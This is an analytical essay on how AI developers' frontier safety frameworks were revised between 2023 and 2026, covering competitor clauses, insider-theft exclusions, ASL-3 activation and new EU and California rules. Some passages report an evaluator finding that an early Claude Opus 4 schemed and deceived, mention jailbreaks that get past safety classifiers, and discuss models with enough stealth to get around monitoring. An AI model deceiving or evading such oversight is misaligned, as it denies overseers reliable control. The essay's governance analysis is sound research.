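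Thirteen months later, in version 2.0, Anthropic introduced its first competitor clause. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another company passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. If Anthropic lowered them, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Anthropic kept the clause word for word in version 2.2, of May 2025.

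Anthropic's clause was looser than the one OpenAI wrote six months later. It set no standard of proof and did not require Anthropic to stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic also assumed that its own contribution to the risk "would be small", whereas OpenAI has to assess its contribution in each case. But the clause was a footnote to Anthropic's rule on board approval of policy changes, which suggests the board would have had to approve any lowering of safeguards. Section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework names no one who must approve an adjustment.

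Under its February 2025 framework, Meta must stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already enabled the same scenario, Meta's model would not do so uniquely, and Meta would no longer have to stop developing it. Meta would still have to withhold a model that it rated "high".

The other companies kept rivals' models out of their main definitions of dangerous misuse. OpenAI had chosen a 2021 baseline and Anthropic a 2023 one, while version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. These companies therefore still have to recognise that a model is dangerous even if a rival has a similar one, and can take the rival's model into account only when deciding what safeguards to apply.

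If a model reaches a critical capability level (CCL) for misuse, Google DeepMind may consider whether another public model has reached the same CCL with less effective safeguards. The company reasons that if other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the marginal risk of releasing its own "is likely low". It may also accept less security than it recommends if its protection matches or exceeds that of similar models. Google DeepMind doesn't specify which models, so it could choose the least secure. For models that accelerate AI research, it still compares its security with that of rivals but leaves them out of its criteria for deployment safeguards. This is sensible because a rival's weak safeguards don't make Google's own model safer to use inside Google.

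By February 2026, Anthropic no longer needed an exception, because version 3.0 of its framework separated the measures it expected to take regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it would not commit to following alone. Appendix A describes when rivals' conduct would oblige Anthropic to do more. The promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

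- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
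- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

One careless rival close to the frontier cancels both of Anthropic's promises to delay, because Anthropic is then neither clearly ahead nor surrounded by careful competitors. Under section 4.3, OpenAI's safeguards stay in place if it cannot establish what a rival is doing, whereas the same uncertainty leaves Anthropic with no duty to delay under its appendix. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but this does not oblige it to do so.

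In exchange, Anthropic agreed to disclose more. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how that affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

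| Text | Trigger | Conditions | Floor | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0, September 2023 | Extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state | Consult governments | None | Public case "to the extent possible" |
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Rival passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Seek US regulation | None | Acknowledge the overall risk |
| Meta, February 2025 | Another model already enables the scenario | Part of the definition of "critical" | No release if the model is still "high" | Not part of the test |
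| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation, no meaningful rise in overall risk | More protective than the rival | Announce the adjustment, share evidence |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | Similar public models have weaker protection | Internal review of the safety case | For security, may match similar models | No duty to announce |
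| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies on marginal risk | Board and Trust approve if the argument is major | Existing ASL-3 protections for known chemical and biological weapons | Published comparison and reasoning |

### What a second unprotected model adds

A hypothetical example shows when marginal-risk reasoning works. Suppose 100 people a year try to make a biological weapon, and none can succeed without a capable AI model. With an unprotected model, each has a 1 per cent chance of success. If Company A releases such a model and 80 of the 100 can get it, the expected number of attacks rises from zero to 0.8 a year.

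Company B then releases an equally capable model, also unprotected. It reaches 80 people too, but 70 of them already have A's model. B gives only ten more people access to such a model, so it adds 0.1 attacks a year, an eighth of what A added. Even if B spends heavily on safeguards, it can prevent only those 0.1 attacks a year.

The result changes if any of the assumptions does:

| Assumption | Attacks B adds in the year |
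|---|---|
| A's model is equally capable and stays available | 0.1 |
| A withdraws its model after six months | 0.45 |
| A has built its model but not released it | 0.8 |
| B's model gives its users a 3 per cent chance | 1.7 |

If A withdraws its model, B adds 0.05 attacks in the first half of the year and 0.4 in the second, when its model is the only one left. A company that lowers its safeguards because of a rival therefore needs to restore them when the rival improves, but neither OpenAI's clause nor Anthropic's 2024 footnote explicitly requires this.

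If company A has not released its model, attackers can't use it, so company B's release does as much harm as A's would have. OpenAI's clause can still apply once a rival has developed a model, and Anthropic's footnote could apply even earlier. OpenAI's condition on overall risk should keep it from relaxing its safeguards in this case, if the company applies the condition honestly.

The last row matters because a threshold is only a minimum, so two models can both be High, or reach the same CCL, while one is far more useful to an attacker. With B's better model available, the expected total is 2.5 attacks a year, of which A's model alone would have caused 0.8.

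Even when the models are equally capable, the companies' separate marginal risk figures leave out most of the harm. Together the two models cause 0.9 attacks a year, but each company can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own model would prevent only 0.1. The two figures add up to 0.2, which leaves out the other 0.7.

### Three companies and the laxest rival

OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival addresses a different danger, that companies will undercut each other. Suppose companies A, B and C block 99, 95 and 90 per cent of dangerous requests, and each may relax as long as it stays one point above its laxest rival. A and B can drop to 91, but C can't drop because it is already the laxest.

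If every company follows this rule and measures accurately, the lowest level in the industry never falls. Without the rule, A could respond to C's 90 per cent by dropping to 85, and C could respond by dropping to 80. But the rule sets no fixed minimum, because the permitted level depends on C's level. If C abandons its framework and drops to 70 per cent, the rule lets A and B drop to 71.

The last column below gives the chance that an attacker who makes the same request to all three companies gets an answer from at least one, assuming the companies' safeguards fail independently.

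| Stage | A blocks | B blocks | C blocks | Attacker gets an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 99% | 95% | 90% | 15% |
| A and B relax | 91% | 91% | 90% | 25% |
| C abandons its framework | 91% | 91% | 70% | 42% |
| A and B relax again | 71% | 71% | 70% | 65% |

If A and B had kept their original safeguards, C's drop would have raised the attacker's chance of success to 34 per cent instead of 65. A and B remained more protective than C throughout, so requiring them to do so would not, on its own, have stopped them from relaxing their safeguards. OpenAI's condition on overall risk should have stopped them, but only if the company considers attackers who try several models. A company that assumes every attacker will go straight to C will conclude that relaxing its own safeguards adds almost no risk.

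Mistakes can weaken safeguards even if every company follows the rule. Suppose all three companies block 99 per cent of requests, but each underestimates its rivals by three points. A believes the others are at 96 and relaxes to 97. B then believes A is at 94 and relaxes to 95, after which C believes B is at 92 and relaxes to 93. Each company, when it relaxes, thinks it is still one point safer than its laxest rival but is actually the laxest of the three. OpenAI's demands for rigorous confirmation and shared evidence help prevent such errors, and would help more if an outsider checked the measurements.

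### Whether the careful company should wait for the others

Anthropic defended its 2026 rewrite by saying that fixed commitments can penalise a careful company without making the world safer. If one developer pauses while others continue, it argued, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Google DeepMind had used a similar argument in February 2025 to justify making its own commitments conditional.

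Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. A rival without such monitoring can use that computing power to train models or serve customers. If customers switch to that rival, more people use the less protected model, an effect that the calculations above do not include.

The objection to marginal-risk reasoning is that it treats rivals' behaviour as fixed, although companies influence one another. Anthropic wrote in version 2.2 that it hoped to set an industry standard by sharing its approach. If rivals copy its safeguards when it raises them, they may also follow when it lowers them. The clauses can also trigger one another. OpenAI's depends on whether a rival lacks comparable safeguards, whatever the rival's reason, so a company that relaxed under its own competitor clause could give OpenAI grounds to use section 4.3.

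Anthropic's 2023 footnote still answers the weaker forms of the argument for relaxing safeguards well. A rival's unprotected model may reduce the benefit of a company's safeguards, but if the company's own model helps people carry out an attack, the company has still helped them. The argument is weakest where the models differ in ability, where attackers can combine them, or where the danger comes from the company's own model acting against its developers.

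The collective-action problem is a better reason for a common minimum than for letting each company decide how far to relax. Anthropic itself wrote that the best solution was probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action among frontier labs, combined with government intervention, so that safety keeps pace with capabilities. A fixed legal minimum would limit how far a company could lower its standards to match its rivals. It would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful, since rivals would have to meet it too.

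### Whether any company has used such a clause

Neither Anthropic's policy log, whose latest entry is from August 2026, nor OpenAI's announcement of its first Critical model records the use of a competitor clause. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers paused and careless ones went ahead, "has not yet arisen". It rewrote its policy in anticipation of that situation and dropped the 2024 footnote without having announced any use of it. The contents page of version 3.4, issued in July 2026, still lists the appendix on competitors.

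OpenAI's clause also remained available. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. That September, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards for Astra rather than an adjustment to match a rival.

These documents don't rule out using the same reasoning less visibly. Anthropic would now put a marginal-risk argument in one of its Risk Reports, which it publishes separately from the policy. OpenAI's advisory group can consider rivals' models under section 4.2 without declaring an adjustment, and Google DeepMind can do so in a safety case without having to tell the public.

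## March to July 2025: changes made as the thresholds first applied

Anthropic released its first model under ASL-3 in May 2025, and OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July. Until then, neither company had needed the stronger safeguards its framework described. Anthropic revised its policy twice in the two months before its release, the second time eight days before.

A company has not broken a commitment if it revises it before having to meet it. It can also meet every commitment in its current framework because it has just made one of them easier to meet.

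### Version 2.1: thresholds above ASL-3

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy had one weapons threshold, which concerned people with basic scientific training. In version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, Anthropic added a higher threshold for a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme that had its own experts. The company provisionally defined such help as raising a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state bioweapons team. It also split its AI research threshold in two.

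| Threshold | What the model can do | Required safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon | ASL-3 deployment and security |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state programme | ASL-4 deployment and security expected, but not yet described |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security and a written case on misaligned goals |
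| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by fitting two years' growth into one | At least ASL-4 security, with a written case expected |

The numbering is confusing because a model that reaches AI R&D-4 needs only ASL-3 security. The split raised the minimum for the higher threshold from ASL-3 security to a standard that should stop thieves working for a state. For the lower threshold, Anthropic now promised to make the case on misaligned goals, which it had previously only expected to require. The case must identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing such goals and explain how Anthropic has reduced them to an acceptable level.

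Anthropic also promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This replaced what remained of its 2023 promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In the changelog, Anthropic argued that the old promise added needless complexity because dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The argument about levels is sound, since a model might automate research long before it could help a state build weapons. But the new promise lets Anthropic write the next definitions while it is already upgrading its safeguards.

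The additions mattered within weeks because Anthropic has to show that a model doesn't need ASL-4 before releasing it under ASL-3. Until 31 March, it had no published weapons threshold above CBRN-3 to compare a model with. Even then, Obsolete noted after hearing from the company, the policy still lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" promised in 2023. Anthropic published an account of such tests only when it released the model, in a report on the model's abilities and risks called a system card, where it described its work on the ASL-4 threats as "still preliminary".

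### Version 2.2: the insiders left out

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote to its ASL-3 security standard about theft of model weights by its own employees. In version 2.1, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, it excluded all "sophisticated" insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

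Anthropic defined a "sophisticated insider" by access rather than skill, as anyone who has lasting access to "systems that process model weights" or can request access for a limited time. This includes an engineer who can apply for a few hours on such a system and decides to copy the weights and sell them, even if she has no government backing or special talent for theft. Version 2.2 no longer requires the controls against her that version 2.1 did.

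| Who tries to steal the weights | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside criminal gang | Covered | Covered |
| Employee who cannot get access to systems that process weights | Covered | Covered |
| Employee who has or can request access, acting alone | Covered | Excluded |
| Employee working for a state, without great sophistication | Covered | Excluded |
| Highly sophisticated employee working for a state | Excluded | Excluded |

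The definitions also overlap. Anthropic defines a "basic" insider, who is still covered, as someone without access. An employee who could request access but hasn't fits both definitions.

Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" on its policy page and explained it in its changelog. At CBRN-3, the danger was that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model. The company thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past all of a model's protections, than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they would add little to the total risk. At AI R&D-4, the main danger was that a model would sabotage the company from within, which requires no theft.

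On 23 May, the day after the launch, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote a post collected in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025) that accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute". He doubted that the change was small, because the company had not explained which systems it meant or how many employees could access them. If the phrase covered everyone who could work with the weights without going through a tightly restricted interface, it might include a large share of the technical staff.

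He also argued that the exclusion weakened protection against attackers the standard still covers. Criminal gangs often break into a company by taking over an employee's account. If Anthropic cannot stop an employee with access from taking the weights, it may not be able to stop a gang using that employee's password. Staff would also find it harder to judge the company's security, since the easiest way is to ask how they would steal the weights themselves.

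Anthropic's reasoning is strongest for biological weapons, where Greenblatt had some sympathy with it, because a dishonest employee is unlikely to be planning a pandemic. But a thief who sells the weights or posts them online can give many people an unguarded model. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the report Anthropic published with the launch, says that stolen weights could allow the "persistent and unfettered access" that the company's threat model depends on.

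The reasoning is weaker for AI research. Anthropic requires ASL-3 security at AI R&D-4, which makes little sense if theft hardly matters there. Greenblatt pointed out that if such a model were stolen, it could speed up a less careful developer's work. ASL-3 security also has to be good enough for every model up to the next threshold, AI R&D-5, which is very high.

The *Obsolete* article on the ASL-4 promise, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, did not mention the insider change. When readers raised it under a repost of the article, a reply that appears to be Lovely's called it "a more significant walkback" than the one he had reported. That seems right, because the ASL-4 promise concerned when Anthropic would publish definitions, while the footnote removed a group of likely thieves from a standard the company was about to apply.

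Saying that Anthropic made the change "quietly" is less fair, because the company published a redline, a changelog entry with its reasons and a summary on its policy page. It did play the change down, since a reader who sees "sophisticated insiders" in a summary will not guess that the term can include an ordinary engineer.

### Whether the change concealed a breach

Greenblatt's more serious suspicion was that Anthropic had already breached its own policy. The company has to apply ASL-3 security as soon as it cannot rule out that a model needs it. If the security it had ready met the new standard but not the old one, Anthropic may have been in breach from the time it could no longer rule out that need until 14 May.

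Greenblatt also gave innocent explanations. Anthropic might have briefly met the old standard with measures too burdensome to maintain, or it might have kept the weights only in secure storage until the policy changed. It might have reached its decision about the model after 14 May, though he hoped not, because that would have left at most eight days before release. The policy allowed interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, so an unfinished security programme was not automatically a breach.

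The timing still raises the suspicion that Anthropic lowered the standard so that it could meet it. The company wrote that it had decided to prepare the stronger protections after launching its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, so it was lowering the standard while working towards it. The evidence is not enough to confirm the suspicion, but an outside reviewer could determine whether it is right with the date of the decision and a list of the controls in place.

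Anthropic also did more to guard against insiders than its policy required. One of the controls it described at launch applies to the people whom the footnote excludes. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. In its announcement, Anthropic also promised to keep improving its protection against "more sophisticated insider threats". It could drop these extra protections without amending the policy.

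### Claude Opus 4 and the start of ASL-3

Anthropic announced the ASL-3 protections on 22 May (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). They applied to Claude Opus 4, the larger of the two models the company released that day, while the smaller, Claude Sonnet 4, stayed under ASL-2.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes the trial that provided the most direct evidence. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

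| Group | Average score | Multiple of the control score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had judged beforehand that a multiple of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's multiple was below 2.8, and every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure. But Anthropic thought the result was too close to 2.8 to rule out ASL-3. That was sensible with so few participants. If the control group had averaged 20 per cent instead of 25, Opus 4's multiple would have been 3.15.

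Other tests gave similar results. In two long virology exercises, a model had to design a workflow and write laboratory protocols. A score below 50 per cent would rule out ASL-3 abilities, and a score above 80 per cent would indicate them. Opus 4 scored 83 per cent on one exercise and 72 per cent on the other, counting several attempts. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned the models over three days. They found substantially greater risk in parts of the process, but also found that Opus 4 still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

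Anthropic called its decision "precautionary" and "provisional" because it had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold. It wrote in its announcement that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution", which understates the policy. Under the burden of proof Anthropic had adopted in October 2024, the safeguards were compulsory once it failed to rule out ASL-3. The rule worked as intended, since Opus 4 got the stronger protections even though its trial result was acceptable.

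Anthropic applied the same rule less strictly to Sonnet 4, the smaller model. Sonnet 4 scored 55 and 63.5 per cent on the virology exercises, a range where the company's method called for further evaluation. Anthropic relied partly on the trial to clear it, but the participants had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable. The company planned more testing but didn't expect the outcome to change. Greenblatt was sceptical that Anthropic could rule out ASL-3 for models such as Sonnet 4.

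The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, which are separate language models that read users' messages and Claude's replies and block dangerous material as it appears. Anthropic trained them on invented examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless conversations. It did not try to block single facts, such as the formula for the nerve agent sarin, because the people it was worried about would need help over a long series of steps. Vetted organisations could get exemptions.

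The threshold covers four kinds of weapon, but according to a footnote in the activation report, the classifiers at first dealt only with biological ones. Outsiders who tried to defeat the classifiers found a small number of jailbreaks that might have worked, and Anthropic wrote that it had fixed the weaknesses. It also offered rewards for reporting new jailbreaks, paid firms to watch for them on public forums and black markets, and aimed to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of each discovery. In a separate report on these safeguards, Anthropic concluded that they substantially increased the time and skill an attacker would need.

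Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. An unusual one limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model weights. Because the files are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out at that speed, which gives the company a chance to notice. Anthropic also reported that 5.2 per cent of its employees worked on security and related tasks, near the bottom of the range in its policy and below the share it had given a year earlier.

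### ChatGPT agent and OpenAI's first High rating

OpenAI published its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) on 17 July 2025. The product could browse websites, run code and work with a user's files. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, the level at which version 2 of its framework requires stronger safeguards. The company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The next day, Fortune (2025) went further than OpenAI and reported that the rating meant the model could give such help.

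The test results alone do not explain the new rating. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* found that the agent performed much like earlier OpenAI models such as o3, which the company had released in April without treating it as High. Either the new tools justified more caution, or OpenAI had become less willing to assume its models fell below the threshold. Greenblatt had written in May that o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed about as likely as Opus 4 to cross Anthropic's threshold. If he was right, the three companies made different decisions about similar models, and the dates on which they activated safeguards reflect their caution as much as the models' capabilities.

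OpenAI had argued that its earlier releases were safe because the models were not capable enough to cause severe harm. After the rating, it had to show that the agent's safeguards worked. According to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, the safeguards were "load-bearing" for the first time, so a weakness in them could expose people to a danger that OpenAI could no longer rule out. The company trained the model to refuse dangerous biological requests and monitored its use with classifiers. According to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran outside tests and tried to break the safeguards, and OpenAI offered rewards for finding ways to extract dangerous biological information.

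Anthropic and OpenAI thus both applied their stronger safeguards without proof that a threshold had been crossed. In 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Both companies erred on the side of safety in these two cases, but this precautionary approach left the timing to their own judgement.

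### Reports that came late or not at all

Companies were less consistent about publishing their evidence. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its flagship model, in March 2025. Obsolete reported that Google published no safety report on the model for weeks, and that the first one, in April, had little detail. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. Its framework makes the same distinction, requiring an approved safety case only for general availability. But Google soon opened the experimental model to all users of its chatbot, who could do as much harm with a model labelled "experimental" as with a finished one.

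In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul pledge. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. The pledge calls for public transparency about how companies carry out their frameworks, but sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model. The parliamentarians therefore had a good case that Google had defeated the pledge's purpose, but a weaker one that it had broken a specific term.

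OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, just before it replaced its framework, and published no system card for it. The company said GPT-4.1 did not need one because it was not a frontier model. This is plausible, since the model was less capable than OpenAI's best reasoning models. But OpenAI itself decides which of its models count as frontier models, so it also decides which models a promise about frontier models covers.

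xAI had the weakest record. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 and presented it as one of the most capable models in the world, but did not publish a model card until August. It could not claim, as OpenAI had for GPT-4.1, that the model was behind the frontier. Nor did it have a finished framework at the time of release, since the final version it had planned for May was still overdue.

The length of testing was a separate concern. In April, according to Obsolete, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation can replace the hand-marking of a set of biology questions, but it is a less convincing answer for studies with human participants. In Anthropic's trial, participants spent up to two days writing their plans, before any grading. Anthropic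 also observed that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold.

The system card for Opus 4 shows what readers miss when a company publishes late. It contains results unfavourable to Anthropic, including advice from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, against releasing an early version because it schemed and deceived so often. A reader who commented on the repost of Obsolete's article criticised Anthropic for not hiring Apollo again to test the final version, a criticism nobody could have made without the card. The same reader thought it far worse that other companies neither admitted such risks nor had reasonable safeguards.

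### Changed, followed or broken

The events of these months look different when the text in force on the day is the standard.

| Event | The rule | Conduct under the text in force |
|---|---|---|
| No ASL-4 tests defined before ASL-3 | Loosened in October 2024, dropped in March 2025 | No clear breach, though the 2023 promise went unmet |
| Insiders with access excluded | Loosened on 14 May 2025 | Followed after that date, uncertain before it |
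| Opus 4 released under ASL-3 | In force since October 2024 | Followed |
| Sonnet 4 released under ASL-2 | In force since October 2024 | Followed on thin evidence |
| ChatGPT agent treated as High | In force since April 2025 | Followed, as a precaution |
| GPT-4.1 released without a system card | Replaced around the time of release | Depends on whether it was a frontier model |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro report late | No deadline | Disputed under the Seoul pledge |
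| Grok 4 report late | Only a draft framework | Planned date for the final framework missed |
| Shorter tests at OpenAI | No minimum length | No breach established |

The table shows few clear breaches, mainly because the promises were narrow, vague or recently amended. A record of compliance is therefore weak evidence by itself that a framework restrains a company. Lovely asked Anthropic what a commitment means if the company can take it back without public scrutiny. A spokesperson disputed that the policy "can be updated at any time" and cited the rule that the board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

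This is a real procedural limit, but the company's own governing bodies apply it, and one of them, the Trust, was behind schedule in appointing directors. Obsolete, citing an earlier TIME report, noted that the Trust was due to have appointed three of Anthropic's five directors by November 2024. In May 2025, the company's website listed only four directors.

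## After the EU code: revisions from July 2025 to December 2026

Until July 2025, only the Seoul pledge required a company to explain revisions to its framework publicly, and no regulator could enforce the pledge. The EU published its code on 10 July 2025 to give companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. In September, California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53.

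### What the law requires when a framework changes

Signatories to the EU code must reassess their framework at least every twelve months, and sooner if they have reason to think it is inadequate or they aren't following it. Each time they update it, they must write a changelog that explains how and why it changed. They then have five business days to give the new version to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. The public may see less than the AI Office, because the code lets companies publish a summary.

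California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework and review it every year. If they materially modify it, they must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. The state can also fine a developer for failing to follow its own framework.

| | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million |
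| Regular review | Every twelve months | Every year |
| Explanation of changes | Changelog saying how and why | Justification for material modifications |
| Who receives it | AI Office, within five business days | The public, within thirty days |
| Duties apply from | 2 August 2025, under the AI Act | 1 January 2026 |
| Fines possible from | 2 August 2026, under the AI Act | 1 January 2026 |

The code is voluntary, but a company that declines to sign must show its compliance with the AI Act another way. AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models* reports that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed by August 2025 and that Meta had declined. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the duties on frameworks. Every new framework text discussed below appeared before August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine companies.

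Zhu points out that neither law obliges a company to identify each commitment it has changed, and that SB 53 doesn't define a material modification. A company that shortened its list of dangerous abilities and dropped its outside testers in the same revision could justify the new text as a response to better science without mentioning the testers. The EU's requirement to say "how" the text changed comes closer to requiring a list of changes, but the company still chooses the level of detail.

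### xAI's final framework

xAI published its finished framework on 20 August 2025. In the February draft, it had expected outsiders to test its safeguards by attacking them. This external red-teaming was gone from the final text, and xAI had softened "would" to "may".

Both changes loosened the text. But the draft had applied only to models that xAI had not yet begun to develop, so the company was withdrawing plans more than promises already in force. xAI didn't explain either change, and Zhu found no changelog, announcement or other account from the company for any of its four revisions up to June 2026.

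### Google DeepMind's version 3.0

Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its framework on 22 September 2025. Its most visible addition was a critical capability level (CCL) for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, to a degree that could reasonably lead to severe harm. The EU code requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, which probably explains the timing.

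Google DeepMind recommended only SL2 security for such a model, because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself in other ways. That slowness is probably also why persuasion did not meet OpenAI's five criteria, whereas Google DeepMind kept the risk in its framework. Google DeepMind labelled the threshold exploratory, but its misuse rules still apply, so a model that reaches the threshold needs an approved safety case before external deployment.

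Google DeepMind also extended its safety case requirement. Version 2.0 required a safety case only before general availability, but version 3.0 requires one before any external deployment of a model that has reached a misuse CCL. For models that can accelerate or automate AI research, the company also needs an approved case before large-scale internal use. The internal requirement is important because a model that does the work of a research team could cause serious harm before any customer has access to it.

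Version 3.0 strengthened the protection against misalignment by requiring the safety case for internal use to address whether the model might get around its safeguards, which can include monitoring, audits and limits on what the model can reach. Google DeepMind made little progress in the section on misalignment, which it now called "illustrative only". It set no conditions there for accepting the risk, and wrote that it "may" monitor a model's written reasoning in high-stakes internal deployments.

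Elsewhere the company removed details that outsiders could have used to check its decisions. It deleted the example of a model that doubles the pace of progress from the lower threshold for AI research. It also changed "can" to "has been used to", so a model that could double the pace of research doesn't reach the threshold until the company has used it and progress has sped up. This change makes the threshold easier to measure but less useful as a warning.

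| Clause | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Not covered | Exploratory CCL | Tighter |
| CBRN attackers | Low-resourced | Low- to medium-resourced | Tighter |
| Safety case before release | General availability | Any external deployment | Tighter |
| Internal use for AI research | No safety case | Safety case before large-scale use | Tighter |
| Acceleration of AI research | Could, for example, double the pace | Has "substantially" raised the pace | Looser |
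| Help with cyberattacks | Cost cut at least tenfold | Enough help to add severe harm | Less exact |
| Who reviews safety cases | Corporate body, with three councils named as examples | "Appropriate governance function" | Looser |
| Safety case after release | Staff update it | Staff may update it | Looser |

The change in the last row weakens the firmest promise in version 2.0. Google DeepMind had committed to updating a model's safety case with what it learned after release, but now commits to doing so only "if deemed necessary". For example, a safety case for a model that helps with cyberattacks might rest on the finding that no known jailbreak gets past its filters, which would no longer be true if someone published a working jailbreak a month after release.

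In the section on updates, Google DeepMind closely followed the EU code in promising to update the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it "has been materially undermined". Under the heading "Past Updates and Changes", however, version 3.0 gives only the dates of the two earlier versions, with links. The company may have given the AI Office a fuller changelog, since the code doesn't require it to publish one.

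### Version 3.1 and the lower thresholds

Google DeepMind tightened its framework again on 17 April 2026. Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the CCLs and concern "significant" rather than "severe" harm. (OpenAI's similarly named Tracked Categories are risk areas, not capability levels.) One of the new levels covers CBRN weapons. The other covers a model with enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the company cannot rule out a serious loss of human control. Google DeepMind assesses the risk of any model that reaches either level and applies safeguards in proportion to the danger.

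The company also raised its recommended security for misuse CCLs from SL2 to a new level, 2+. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the additions include background checks for staff with sensitive access, a dedicated team for insider risk, and simulated attacks by well-funded opponents. Anthropic, by contrast, had excluded many insiders from the threats its ASL-3 standard covers in May 2025.

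Google DeepMind also made its conditions for accepting a model's risk binding. Version 3.0 introduced them with "for example", which left the company free to accept the risk on other grounds, and version 3.1 removed the phrase. But version 3.1 also loosened one condition by letting the company judge its security adequate "based on mitigations already in place", even if it falls short of the recommended level. A new footnote allows the company to skip the full capability assessment for low-risk external deployments, such as a trial with a few trusted testers, if an internal body accepts the remaining risk.

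GovAI's reviewer considered the update a meaningful improvement but found the new governance section thin because it doesn't identify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. The reviewer also noted that the text doesn't distinguish "significant" from "severe" CBRN harm. If staff cannot tell the two apart, they cannot know whether a model has reached the higher level, which is the only one that requires a safety case. Version 3.1 was the first version the company released without a press announcement.

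### Anthropic gives up the unilateral pause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy still required the company to pause training if a model needed ASL-3 security before that security was in place. In version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this requirement with promises to delay, which depend on what its competitors do. Anthropic's announcement explained the new structure at length but didn't mention the pause.

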